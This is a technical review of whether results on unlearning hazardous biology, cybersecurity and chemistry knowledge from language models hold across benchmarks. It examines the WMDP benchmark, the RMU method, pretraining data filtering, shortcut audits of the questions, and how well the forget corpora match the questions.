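# Whether results on unlearning hazardous knowledge hold across benchmarks

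## How unlearning of hazardous knowledge is measured, and what transfer means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge but keeps the rest. It first drew attention as a way to comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers have since used it on large language models to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. They judge success mostly with one set of multiple-choice questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). A method that lowers a model's score on WMDP may or may not lower it on other questions about the same hazards, and anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it does.

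The ideal outcome has an exact definition. Suppose a developer could train the model again from scratch on all the same text except the part to forget. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write $p^*$ for the outputs of that retrained model. Unlearning is then the search, among the output distributions $p$ that a method can reach, for the one closest to it:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

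where $D$ is some measure of distance. Retraining a large model costs too much to do on request, so practical methods approximate $p^*$, usually without a copy of it to compare against. Ren and colleagues also separate removal, which takes the knowledge out of the model, from suppression, which leaves it inside and only keeps it out of the answers. A low test score is compatible with either.

### Why a developer would want the knowledge out

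Companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak would be of little use to an attacker if the model lacked the knowledge. They had in mind closed models, which the public can use only through a company's servers. The company can apply unlearning to these models just before deploying them. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, are a harder case because their developer cannot recall the copies or stop anyone from training them further.

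The main alternative is data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. Their keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In another version of the pipeline, a small classifier checked some of the documents the list had flagged, and those classified as harmless were restored. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment with a classifier that scored every document for harmfulness. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

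Filtering takes a new training run, whereas unlearning works on a finished model and needs only a few hundred updates. A drawback of both is that much of the knowledge they target is dual-use. Vaccine researchers need virology, and network defenders need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that developers give the public the unlearned model and keep the original for vetted users.

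### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers from about two dozen institutions, including the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities, developed the WMDP questions at a cost of more than 200,000 US dollars. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Over half are on cybersecurity, so an average over the whole set is mostly a cybersecurity score. Many papers report the fields separately for that reason or leave chemistry out.

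The question writers began from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these run from choosing an agent through building and testing it to releasing it; in cybersecurity, from gathering information on a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in; and in chemistry, from buying materials to deploying the product. Publishing the most dangerous facts as test questions would have defeated the purpose, so the writers asked instead about precursors to those facts, closely related facts, and components of them, which is what "proxy" in the benchmark's name refers to. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

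Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers assessed the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test.

According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. Unlearning research relies mainly on the first inference, which holds only if the score is low because the knowledge is missing.

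Scoring is automatic. The model receives a question with four options, and its answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability of coming next. Random guessing gets about 25% of questions right.

Along with the questions, the benchmark provides a forget corpus, which contains material the unlearning method should remove, and a retain corpus, which contains material it should keep. For biology, both consist of papers indexed in PubMed. The forget corpus contains papers the question writers had used, and the retain corpus contains general biology papers, excluding any that matched keywords from the hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and the team kept those rated 9 or 10 for the forget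 corpus. The retain corpus came from searches for ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems.

Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability. They also did not allow training on the benchmark's questions. Every WMDP result on unlearning therefore already involves one kind of generalisation, from a body of text to a set of questions, and a poor match between the text and the questions would weaken that generalisation.

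The WMDP benchmark has also shaped data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile their keyword list from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget corpus. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful documents that a model wrote in answer to WMDP questions. Both studies used WMDP in building the filter and then in evaluating it, which makes a test on other material more valuable.

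### How RMU works

Together with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which later papers commonly use as a baseline. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about it so far. RMU scrambles these activations when the text is hazardous and leaves them alone otherwise. In a notation close to that of Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, training minimises

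$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\lVert h(x) - k\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain corpora, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages $x$, $h(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(x)$ is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ has length one, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are numbers the researcher sets.

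RMU first draws a random vector $u$, which stays fixed throughout training. The model processes a passage from the forget corpus, and the first term measures how far its activations are from $k\,u$. Minimising this term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same large, arbitrary vector. The model and its frozen copy then both process a passage from the retain corpus, and the second term measures how far apart their activations are. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. Each update changes the parameters of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, to reduce the weighted sum. To unlearn two fields at once, RMU alternates between biology and cybersecurity batches.

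The later layers work as before, but on hazardous text their input has lost most of its content. Dang and colleagues worked out that if the activation equals $k\,u$ plus a small random error, the model's scores for the next token scatter around a value that does not depend on what the passage said. The model's confidence therefore falls, and it produces wrong or meaningless answers. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues dropped that idea when they found that the effect came from the growth in the size of the activations and that the direction hardly mattered.

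Two practical details are relevant to whether RMU results carry over. First, the settings differ greatly between models. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, $k$ was 6.5 and $\alpha$ was 1,200, while for the larger Yi-34B, $k$ was 300 and $\alpha$ was 350. Second, the team used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as $D_r$ because RMU did better with it than with the retain corpora they had built for each subject, so no part of the training was aimed specifically at preserving knowledge of ordinary virology.

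Circuit breaking is a related method that appears in many of the same comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as training small adapters to turn activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so it has no fixed target point.

### General knowledge, and the share removed

An unlearning method could reduce a model's WMDP score to chance by damaging its general abilities, so researchers also run a second test, usually MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU as a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, some at several levels from elementary to professional. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that it has 15,908 questions. A good unlearning method leaves the MMLU score unchanged, and a drop is a sign of collateral damage.

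Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across tests, because models start from different heights and because guessing earns points. The share removed corrects for both:

$$F = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - c}$$

with $a_0$ the accuracy before unlearning, $a_1$ the accuracy after it, and $c$ the accuracy of pure guessing. If accuracy does not change, $F$ is 0, and if it falls to chance, $F$ is 1. The formula follows from a simple picture in which a model either knows an answer or guesses. If it knows a fraction $q$ of the answers, its accuracy is $q + (1-q)c$, which gives $q = (a-c)/(1-c)$. The proportion of known answers that unlearning takes away is $1 - q_1/q_0$, and this works out to $F$.

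For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues report a biology accuracy of 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after it. Chance is 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy removed is $F = (63.7 - 31.2)/(63.7 - 25) = 32.5/38.7$, or 84%. Under the know-or-guess assumption, the share of answers known fell from about 52% to about 8%. Cybersecurity accuracy fell by less than half as many points, from 44.0% to 28.2%, but the share removed was almost the same, at $15.8/19.0$, or 83%. The table adds three older methods that the team tried on the same model, with shares calculated from the published accuracies.

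| Zephyr-7B | Biology accuracy | Share removed | Cybersecurity accuracy | Share removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.7% | – | 44.0% | – | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 11% | 39.5% | 24% | 44.7% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 51% | 39.3% | 25% | 51.2% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35% | 35.0% | 47% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 84% | 28.2% | 83% | 57.1% |

RMU scores best in every column, but not against strong competitors, since SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers. Its MMLU score drops by only one point, but that score is an average over 57 subjects and barely reflects damage to two of them. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. By the same formula, RMU removed 97% of the model's above-chance accuracy on these questions, a larger share than it removed on the hazardous ones. On MMLU's computer security questions, it removed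 50%.

An end score alone can mislead in another way. In the Anthropic filtering experiment, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, slightly below Zephyr's biology score after RMU. But the unfiltered model started close to chance, and the share removed, $F$, was only 33%, as Chen and colleagues report. The low start also makes $F$ imprecise. They report a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy, which makes $F$ uncertain by nearly six percentage points if the margins are independent. The same margins on Zephyr's biology scores would make $F$ uncertain by about one point.

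The formula counts every correct answer above chance as hazardous knowledge, but some models can pick out answers from the options alone, and some questions are innocuous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions not to be dangerous, so the ideal score for that study's model after unlearning would be nearer 30% than 25%.

### TOFU and MUSE

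Two other benchmarks recur in this literature, and neither concerns weapons. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and trained models on these pairs so that the facts had only one known source. An unlearning method must then make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and a statistical test compares the resulting model with one never trained on those authors.

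*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight methods for unlearning BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model still recites the text, still knows its facts, reveals that it was trained on the text, and keeps its other abilities. It also tests how well each method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

Both benchmarks can supply a reference model trained without the forget text, which stands in for $p^*$. WMDP lacks such a model, but it applies to models as they come. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) considers this more realistic than TOFU, where the experimenter first has to teach the model the facts it will later forget. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes WMDP as a probe of suppressed capability, which it distinguishes from memory for facts about particular people or things.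 Making a model forget an invented novelist's birthplace is thus weak evidence that the same method would work on virology, which a model has learned from thousands of overlapping documents.

### What could transfer, and across what

A finding from one test transfers when it also holds on another. Papers on unlearning report four kinds of findings, and whether a finding transfers depends on its kind.

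An absolute result, such as "accuracy falls to 31%", can transfer only between tests that use the same scale and the same chance level. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tests one method on both WMDP and MUSE. It reports WMDP results as accuracy, where lower is better, and MUSE results as scores on six criteria, where higher is better, so figures from one can't be matched to figures from the other.

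The share of above-chance accuracy that unlearning removes transfers better between benchmarks than the drop in percentage points, because it adjusts for different starting scores and chance levels. It also matters most for safety, since it estimates how much of the knowledge a model still shows. For example, RMU removed 84% and 83% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy in two fields, although the point drops differed.

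A ranking puts methods in order from best to worst. In the table above, RMU comes first in both fields, but SCRUB beats SSD on biology and loses to it on cybersecurity, so five of the six pairwise comparisons keep their order. A ranking helps someone choose a method, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. It is also only as reliable as the comparison behind it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning* took its baseline rows from the 2024 WMDP paper instead of running those methods again. It measured unmodified Zephyr at 43.1% on cybersecurity, while Li and colleagues measured 44.0%, so a gap of that size between two methods in such a table means little.

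A causal claim is a claim that some feature of a test or method produces an effect, such as an artefact inflating scores. Supporting it requires an experiment that changes that feature and holds everything else fixed. The direction of the effect may carry over to other tests even if its size does not, and even if the methods rank differently on those tests.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose three unlearning methods are evaluated on two tests of the same hazard. One test has four options per question. The other requires written answers, so guessing earns no credit.

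| | Four options: accuracy | Share removed | Written answer: accuracy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65% | – | 40% | – |
| Method A | 29% | 90% | 24% | 40% |
| Method B | 41% | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Method C | 53% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The ranking transfers perfectly, but the scores and the shares of knowledge removed do not. Method A seems to have removed nearly all of the knowledge by one test and less than half by the other. Someone choosing a method would be right to pick A on either test, but someone who read the 90% as a measure of safety would be badly wrong. Suppose also that both tests contain questions whose wording gives the answer away, and that dropping them lowers the unmodified model's accuracy by eight points on the first test and three on the second. The claim that such questions inflate scores then transfers, but the estimate of the size of the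 effect does not.

When judging transfer, what changes between two tests matters as much as which finding is being compared. The mildest change is to ask new questions about the same hazard in the same format. A change of format keeps the content of a question but alters how the model has to answer it, for example by removing the answer options. The field of hazard can also change, for example from biology to cybersecurity or chemistry. In the WMDP results, Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8% after RMU was used to unlearn biology and cybersecurity, an early warning that unlearning may not transfer across fields.

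The base model that a method starts from can also change, but much of the literature varies it less than the number of papers suggests. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used the WMDP forget corpora, Wikitext, MMLU and Zephyr-7B, the same combination as in 2024, though it added other models. If a dozen papers share this set-up and agree with one another, they show that a result is repeatable, but not that it transfers.

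Changing the benchmark usually changes all of these at once, along with the definition of success. If a method does well on WMDP and badly on MUSE, the cause could be the subject, the format, the way the model acquired the knowledge or the stricter criteria, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are more informative about causes. But a result that holds in each of them may still fail when several things change together, as they would with a real attacker, who writes their own questions and doesn't provide answer options.

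## Audits of the questions: how much of a WMDP score comes from shortcuts

The mildest way to change a benchmark is to leave out some of its questions, such as those that give their answers away. In some multiple-choice questions, for instance, the correct option is longer and more carefully worded than the other three. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still use this cue, so its score stays above the 25% expected from guessing and unlearning looks weaker than it was. Unlearning can also look stronger than it was. A method that garbles all text about biology may leave the model unable to read the options, which lowers the score more than the loss of hazardous knowledge alone would.

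O'Brien and colleagues audited the WMDP biology questions for such giveaways because they needed a fair test of their filtered models. Those models also make the audit more informative, since WMDP has no reference model that never saw the forget text, and a filtered model is the closest substitute available.

### The filtered models

The team trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were half web text and half a mix of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked examples of tasks such as answering questions.

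The team trained one model on all of this text. In both stages, the strong filter dropped every document with two or more terms from the team's keyword list, which removed 9.36% of documents in annealing. The weak filter was identical in the first stage, but in annealing the classifier restored many of the flagged documents, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training. Both repeated a little of their remaining text to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

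These models are weak for their size. The team trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, then spent the rest of the budget on filtering experiments. Six other small open models they tested scored between 61% and 72%. The filters were also imperfect, so a filtered model may still have learned some hazardous material and certainly missed some harmless biology.

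### Answering without the question

The usual test for giveaways is to delete the question and have a model choose from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models on three general benchmarks, including MMLU. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points. To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the correct one, or with blanks. Only a model that remembered the letter could then do well, and none did much better than the baseline.

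O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, which beats chance without using a model. They then showed three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Their own unfiltered model, which is smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, scored slightly lower than it, at 52.79%, even with the questions included. Leaked test questions are unlikely to be the main reason for these scores, since the training data of Llama 3.3, which scored highest, end in December 2023, about three months before WMDP was released.

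The team called a question a shortcut question if all three models answered it correctly from the options. Of the 1,273 questions, 405 (31.81%) met this test. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. At their actual accuracies, they would all have been right on about 179 if their correct answers were independent of one another. The larger overlap shows that the models were responding to something in particular questions, although two of the three come from the same developer and may tend to answer alike.

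The remaining 868 questions are called the robust subset. The name is somewhat too strong, because a question stays in even if two of the three models got it right. The published percentages imply that the three models, without seeing the questions, chose correctly on 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% of the robust subset. Random guessing would have scored about 24%, slightly below 25% because removing every question that all three models got right also removes some lucky guesses. Some usable cues must therefore remain, at least for the strongest of the three.

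An options-only test can't find cues that link the question to the right option, such as an unusual word that appears in both. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made this point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* about tests that show a model only part of each item. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no such test could detect. They also studied SNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence, plus trivial patterns from the first, solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard.

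### What filtering did to each group of questions

The table gives the accuracies O'Brien and colleagues report for the three models. The shares removed use the same formula as for unlearning, with the unfiltered model taking the place of the model before unlearning and each filtered model taking the place of the model after it.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Share removed | 405 shortcut questions | Share removed | 868 robust questions | Share removed |
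|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | – | 73.33% | – | 43.20% | – |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 46% | 49.14% | 50% | 34.68% | 47% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 42% | 56.79% | 34% | 33.87% | 51% |

The unfiltered model's row gives a first estimate of how much of a score comes from shortcuts. Blind guessing would get about 318 of the 1,273 questions right. The model got 672, which is 354 more. Shortcut questions make up less than a third of the benchmark but account for about 196 of those extra correct answers, or 55%. That overstates the effect of shortcuts, because the model surely would have answered some of those questions correctly without them. If it had done only as well on the shortcut questions as on the rest, its total would have been 43.2%, which is 9.6 points lower and would remove about a third of its above-chance score.

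The other six models lose similar amounts, scoring 7.8 to 10.2 points lower on the robust subset than on the full set. An absolute WMDP score therefore does not carry over even to a subset of the same questions. All seven models, including the unfiltered one, rank in the same order on both sets, but they differ widely in ability, which makes the order easy to preserve.

Strong filtering shows why the choice of measure matters. Accuracy fell by 24.2 points on shortcut questions and by 8.5 on robust ones. Taken at face value, those numbers make filtering look nearly three times as effective on questions that a model can answer from the options. But the unfiltered model started 48.3 points above chance on the first group and only 18.2 above it on the second. The shares removed are

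$$\frac{73.33-49.14}{73.33-25} = 50\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{43.20-34.68}{43.20-25} = 47\%$$

which are practically the same. For the weak filter the shares are further apart, at 34% and 51%, and here the larger one is on the robust questions.

Sampling error limits how much can be read into these differences. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.6 points for the filtered models on the robust subset. If the scores are treated as independent, the resulting standard error of the share removed is about 10 percentage points on the robust subset and about 6 on the shortcut questions. The close match under strong filtering could therefore be partly luck, and the 17-point gap under weak filtering could also be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors. The data are consistent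 with the share removed being the same in both groups, but also with a sizeable difference.

They settle even less about which filter is better. On the full set the strong filter comes out ahead, with an accuracy 1.25 points lower. On the robust subset the weak filter leads by 0.81 points, which is seven questions out of 868. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3468 \times 0.6532}{868} + \frac{0.3387 \times 0.6613}{868}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

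or nearly three times the margin. Strictly, this formula is for two separate sets of questions, and both models answered the same ones, which can make a comparison sharper. It would hardly help here. For a margin of seven to be significant at the usual 5% level, there could be at most about a dozen questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two models this close to chance will differ on far more than that. The lead on the full set is also within its standard error, about 1.9 points. So the ranking flips, but neither order was established in the first place. Nor do these calculations allow for the variation that would appear if the team trained the same model twice.

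The two filters differ most on the shortcut questions, where the strong filter's accuracy is 7.7 points lower, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. Anyone who preferred the strong filter based only on the full-set scores would be relying entirely on questions the audit marked as suspect.

The strong-filter model's scores in the table do not add up. Its subset scores correspond to 199 and 301 correct answers, a total of 500, or 39.28% of the full set, but the reported 39.91% corresponds to 508. The other two rows agree with their totals exactly. The same error appears in the shares removed, where the full-set figure of 46% should lie between the figures for the two subsets but is just below both. It is unclear which number is wrong. If all eight missing answers belong to the robust subset, the share removed there is 42% instead of 47%, and if they belong to the shortcut questions, the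 share there is 46% instead of 50%. Either change is smaller than the sampling error.

It would be a mistake to treat 25%, the score expected from random guessing, as the ideal for an unlearned model and to credit a method for every point by which it gets closer. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would probably keep some ability to choose sensibly among four options, so a score near 25% may mean that unlearning has damaged that ability too. In the table, both filtered models score around 40% on the full set, although they were trained without most of the relevant text. Always picking the longest option would score higher than either. Zephyr-7B scored well below both after RMU, at 31.2%, though the comparison is loose because Zephyr is a different model with different training. Circuit breaking likewise brought the unfiltered model's accuracy on the robust subset below that of the filtered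 models. Zephyr also lost nearly all its above-chance accuracy on harmless virology questions, which is consistent with broader damage.

### Whether choosing from the options is a trick

A model can use knowledge of biology to answer a shortcut question without seeing the question itself. One of the four shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues print as examples asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. Three of the options are false statements about influenza and the fourth is textbook virology, so a student who knew the subject could pick it from the options alone. The correct option is also the longest, so a student could pick it by length without knowing any virology. In two of the other three examples the correct option is again the longest, but by only two characters, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

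Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that models use both superficial cues and reasoning about the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models only the answer options and asked them to reason in writing before choosing one. They then classified 180 of the explanations from a school science test. Some relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking messier than the others. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what several had in common, or tried to infer the question. When a model guessed at the missing question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. The researchers treat the explanations as soft evidence, since written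 reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although the explanations passed several standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of a shortcut. It counts a question as flawed only if models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the missing question is wrong. It takes a majority vote of three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 also judges whether the guessed question matches the real one, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after excluding cases where the models had worked out the question. On MMLU the shortcut rate was 12%. Dropping the shortcut questions from all 12 benchmarks in the audit did not change the ranking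 of ten models.

None of those 12 benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge, so it is unknown how many of the 405 WMDP questions would remain under the stricter definition. TruthfulQA is an extreme case, and the drop could be much smaller for questions written by biologists.

The filtered models offer some evidence that giveaways alone do not explain the unfiltered model's success on shortcut questions. Accuracy on these questions fell from 73% to 49% under the strong filter. Removing biology papers from the training text should not affect a model's ability to choose the longest option, so a good part of the unfiltered model's success must have come from what it had read about biology. However, the models in this test saw the questions as well as the options, so the result does not show how Llama 3.3 managed without the questions. A more direct test would give only the options to both the filtered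 and the unfiltered model. If filtering lowered that score too, the unfiltered model must be using knowledge of biology to choose among the options.

The strong-filter model still scored 14 points higher on shortcut questions than on robust ones, and the weak-filter model scored 23 points higher. Giveaways in the questions may explain these gaps, but the filters may also have let through enough general biology for the models to rule out false options.

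Dropping the 405 questions therefore discards some that test real, if easier, knowledge along with the giveaways, and leaves a smaller, harder set. Because the unfiltered model starts closer to chance on this set, the standard error of the share removed rises from about 6 percentage points on the full set to about 10 on the robust subset. Reporting the two groups separately keeps all the questions and lets readers see whether a result depends on the suspect ones. O'Brien and colleagues also scored each answer without listing the options, and generated 1,000 new questions, asking the question-writing model not to make the correct answer the longest.

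### Whether the filtered models were merely unused to the format

A low score can also come from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format. Models trained on many multiple-choice questions do better on them than models that were not, regardless of their knowledge of the subject. If the filters had removed exam-style material along with the hazardous text, the filtered models might have scored poorly for this reason.

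O'Brien and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions was holding the filtered model back. They gave both the unfiltered and the weak-filter model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, which they had first run through the keyword filter to keep hazardous biology out. The unfiltered model's accuracy on the robust subset rose from 43.55% to 45.62%. (The starting score is three questions higher than in the table above, a discrepancy too small to matter.) The weak-filter model's accuracy rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. If unfamiliarity had been holding the filtered model back, the gap between the two should have narrowed, but it was 9.7 points before the extra training and 9.8 points after it.

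The researchers concluded that the filtered model probably lacked the knowledge. They attributed the small effect of practice to the annealing text, which already contained 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of instruction examples that includes many multiple-choice questions. That seems right, but the extra training did not clearly work as practice. It lowered both models' MMLU scores, by 2.1 and 3.2 points, while raising their scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 9.7 and 7.6. The check also left out the strong-filter model.

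This test would be harder to interpret on an unlearned model. Extra training on harmless questions can't give a filtered model much hazardous knowledge that it never had. But an unlearned model may still have the knowledge in suppressed form, and ordinary training can bring it back, as happened with circuit breaking in the same study. If an unlearned model's score rose after practice, it could be because the model had learned the question format or because the knowledge had returned.

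### Cybersecurity and chemistry

No one seems to have published an options-only audit of WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions or 408 chemistry questions, which together make up 65% of the benchmark. Several papers, including *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), still use plain accuracy on the cybersecurity questions as a main measure of forgetting.

 

Sondej and Yang (2025) come closest to auditing these questions, with a small analysis in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. After unlearning cybersecurity facts, they retrained the model on other facts from the same field and looked at which held-out questions it began to answer correctly again. They suspected that some of these were easy to guess. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the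 other seven.

Those percentages represent 11 questions out of 21 and one out of seven. If length had nothing to do with it, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Sondej and Yang looked at answer length only after a language model, shown the same data, had suggested that the correct answers tended to be the most detailed, so their result is only a reason to do a proper audit.

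Such an audit would have to look for shortcuts like the one in their example question about what a setting called "max_len" does in a program for testing software. The correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of an input. Anyone can guess this from the name, but only if they see the question, so a test that shows only the answer options could miss the shortcut. Feng and colleagues described this weakness of options-only tests.

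Some researchers trim the questions for reasons other than removing shortcuts. *RepSelect* (2026) does so to get short answers that can be separated cleanly from harmless text. It starts from a version of WMDP without duplicates or questions that test skills, then drops answers of 60 characters or more and answers such as "all of the above". This leaves 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions, about 15% of each set. The correct answer can still be the longest of the four under this length limit, so the simplest giveaway in the biology questions could remain after the selection.

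No analysis of this kind, even a small one, covers the chemistry questions. Zephyr's 45.8% on them could reflect mostly knowledge, or mostly guessing if the correct options stand out by their length as much as they do in biology.

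## Audits of the text used for unlearning: whether it matches the questions

Even without giveaway questions, a low score is ambiguous because it also depends on how well the forget corpus matches the questions. If the corpus states the facts the questions ask about, a drop in accuracy may mean that the model has lost those facts. If it doesn't, the method must have changed something broader, such as how the model handles any text that reads like virology. Both outcomes can produce the same score, but results on new questions should differ. A model that has lost particular facts should still know hazardous facts that were missing from the corpus, while one that mishandles a whole subject should do badly on new hazardous questions and on harmless ones.

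Some researchers train on text much closer to the test than others do. *EvoMU* (2026) used the WMDP biology questions themselves, options included, as its forget set and measured success by the fall in accuracy on WMDP biology. Li and colleagues had ruled out training on the questions, and a low score reached this way does not show whether the method works on questions it has not trained on. *RepSelect* used text slightly further from the test, with three sentences per question, each paraphrasing the fact behind the correct answer. Using more sentences made unlearning worse, probably because the later ones were of lower quality. The official biology corpus, made of papers the question writers had used, is further from the test than either. The official cybersecurity corpus is probably the furthest, since the WMDP team collected it from GitHub with general search terms.

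### How much of the tested material the corpus contains

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, measured how closely the forget corpus matches the questions by searching it for words from each correct answer, excluding common words and those shorter than seven characters. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Corpus size may explain part of the gap, since the biology corpus has 24,453 documents and the cybersecurity corpus has 1,000. Words from the questions themselves appeared almost every time in both fields, which suggests that a shared word is weak evidence of a match.

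The team then read the first five cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. One correct answer mentions a special character in a password, and the search matched it to "specially" in a passage about memory on Android graphics chips. Another contains "downloads", which appears in the corpus in a router manufacturer's web address. The only real match was a question about a command in Empire, a penetration-testing tool. The corpus shows the same command with a different setting, so a model could answer the question by analogy.

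From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus covers 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Their own figures give about 9%, which is one fifth of 46.1%. Five cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one success in five (by Wilson's method) runs from 4% to 62%, so the corpus could cover between 2% and 29% of the benchmark. The interval is also valid only if the sample was random, and these were the first five matches.

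The search can also miss real coverage, because it ignores words shorter than seven characters, including many acronyms and tool names, and can't recognise a fact that is worded differently. The 46.1% is therefore not an upper bound, although the paper treats it as one. The team also didn't inspect any of the biology matches, so it is unknown how many are coincidences. The audit gives good evidence that the cybersecurity corpus and questions are poorly matched, but the 10–15% estimate is little more than a guess.

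The team discovered the mismatch because its own unlearning method, SHRED, did poorly on these questions. SHRED selects the tokens in each forget passage that the model predicts least accurately, by default half of the passage. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms. It then trains the model to make those tokens less likely and leave its other predictions unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, SHRED lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about three to five points. More aggressive settings lowered it further, but MMLU accuracy collapsed. RMU had lowered the same model's cybersecurity accuracy by nearly 16 points, with little change in MMLU.

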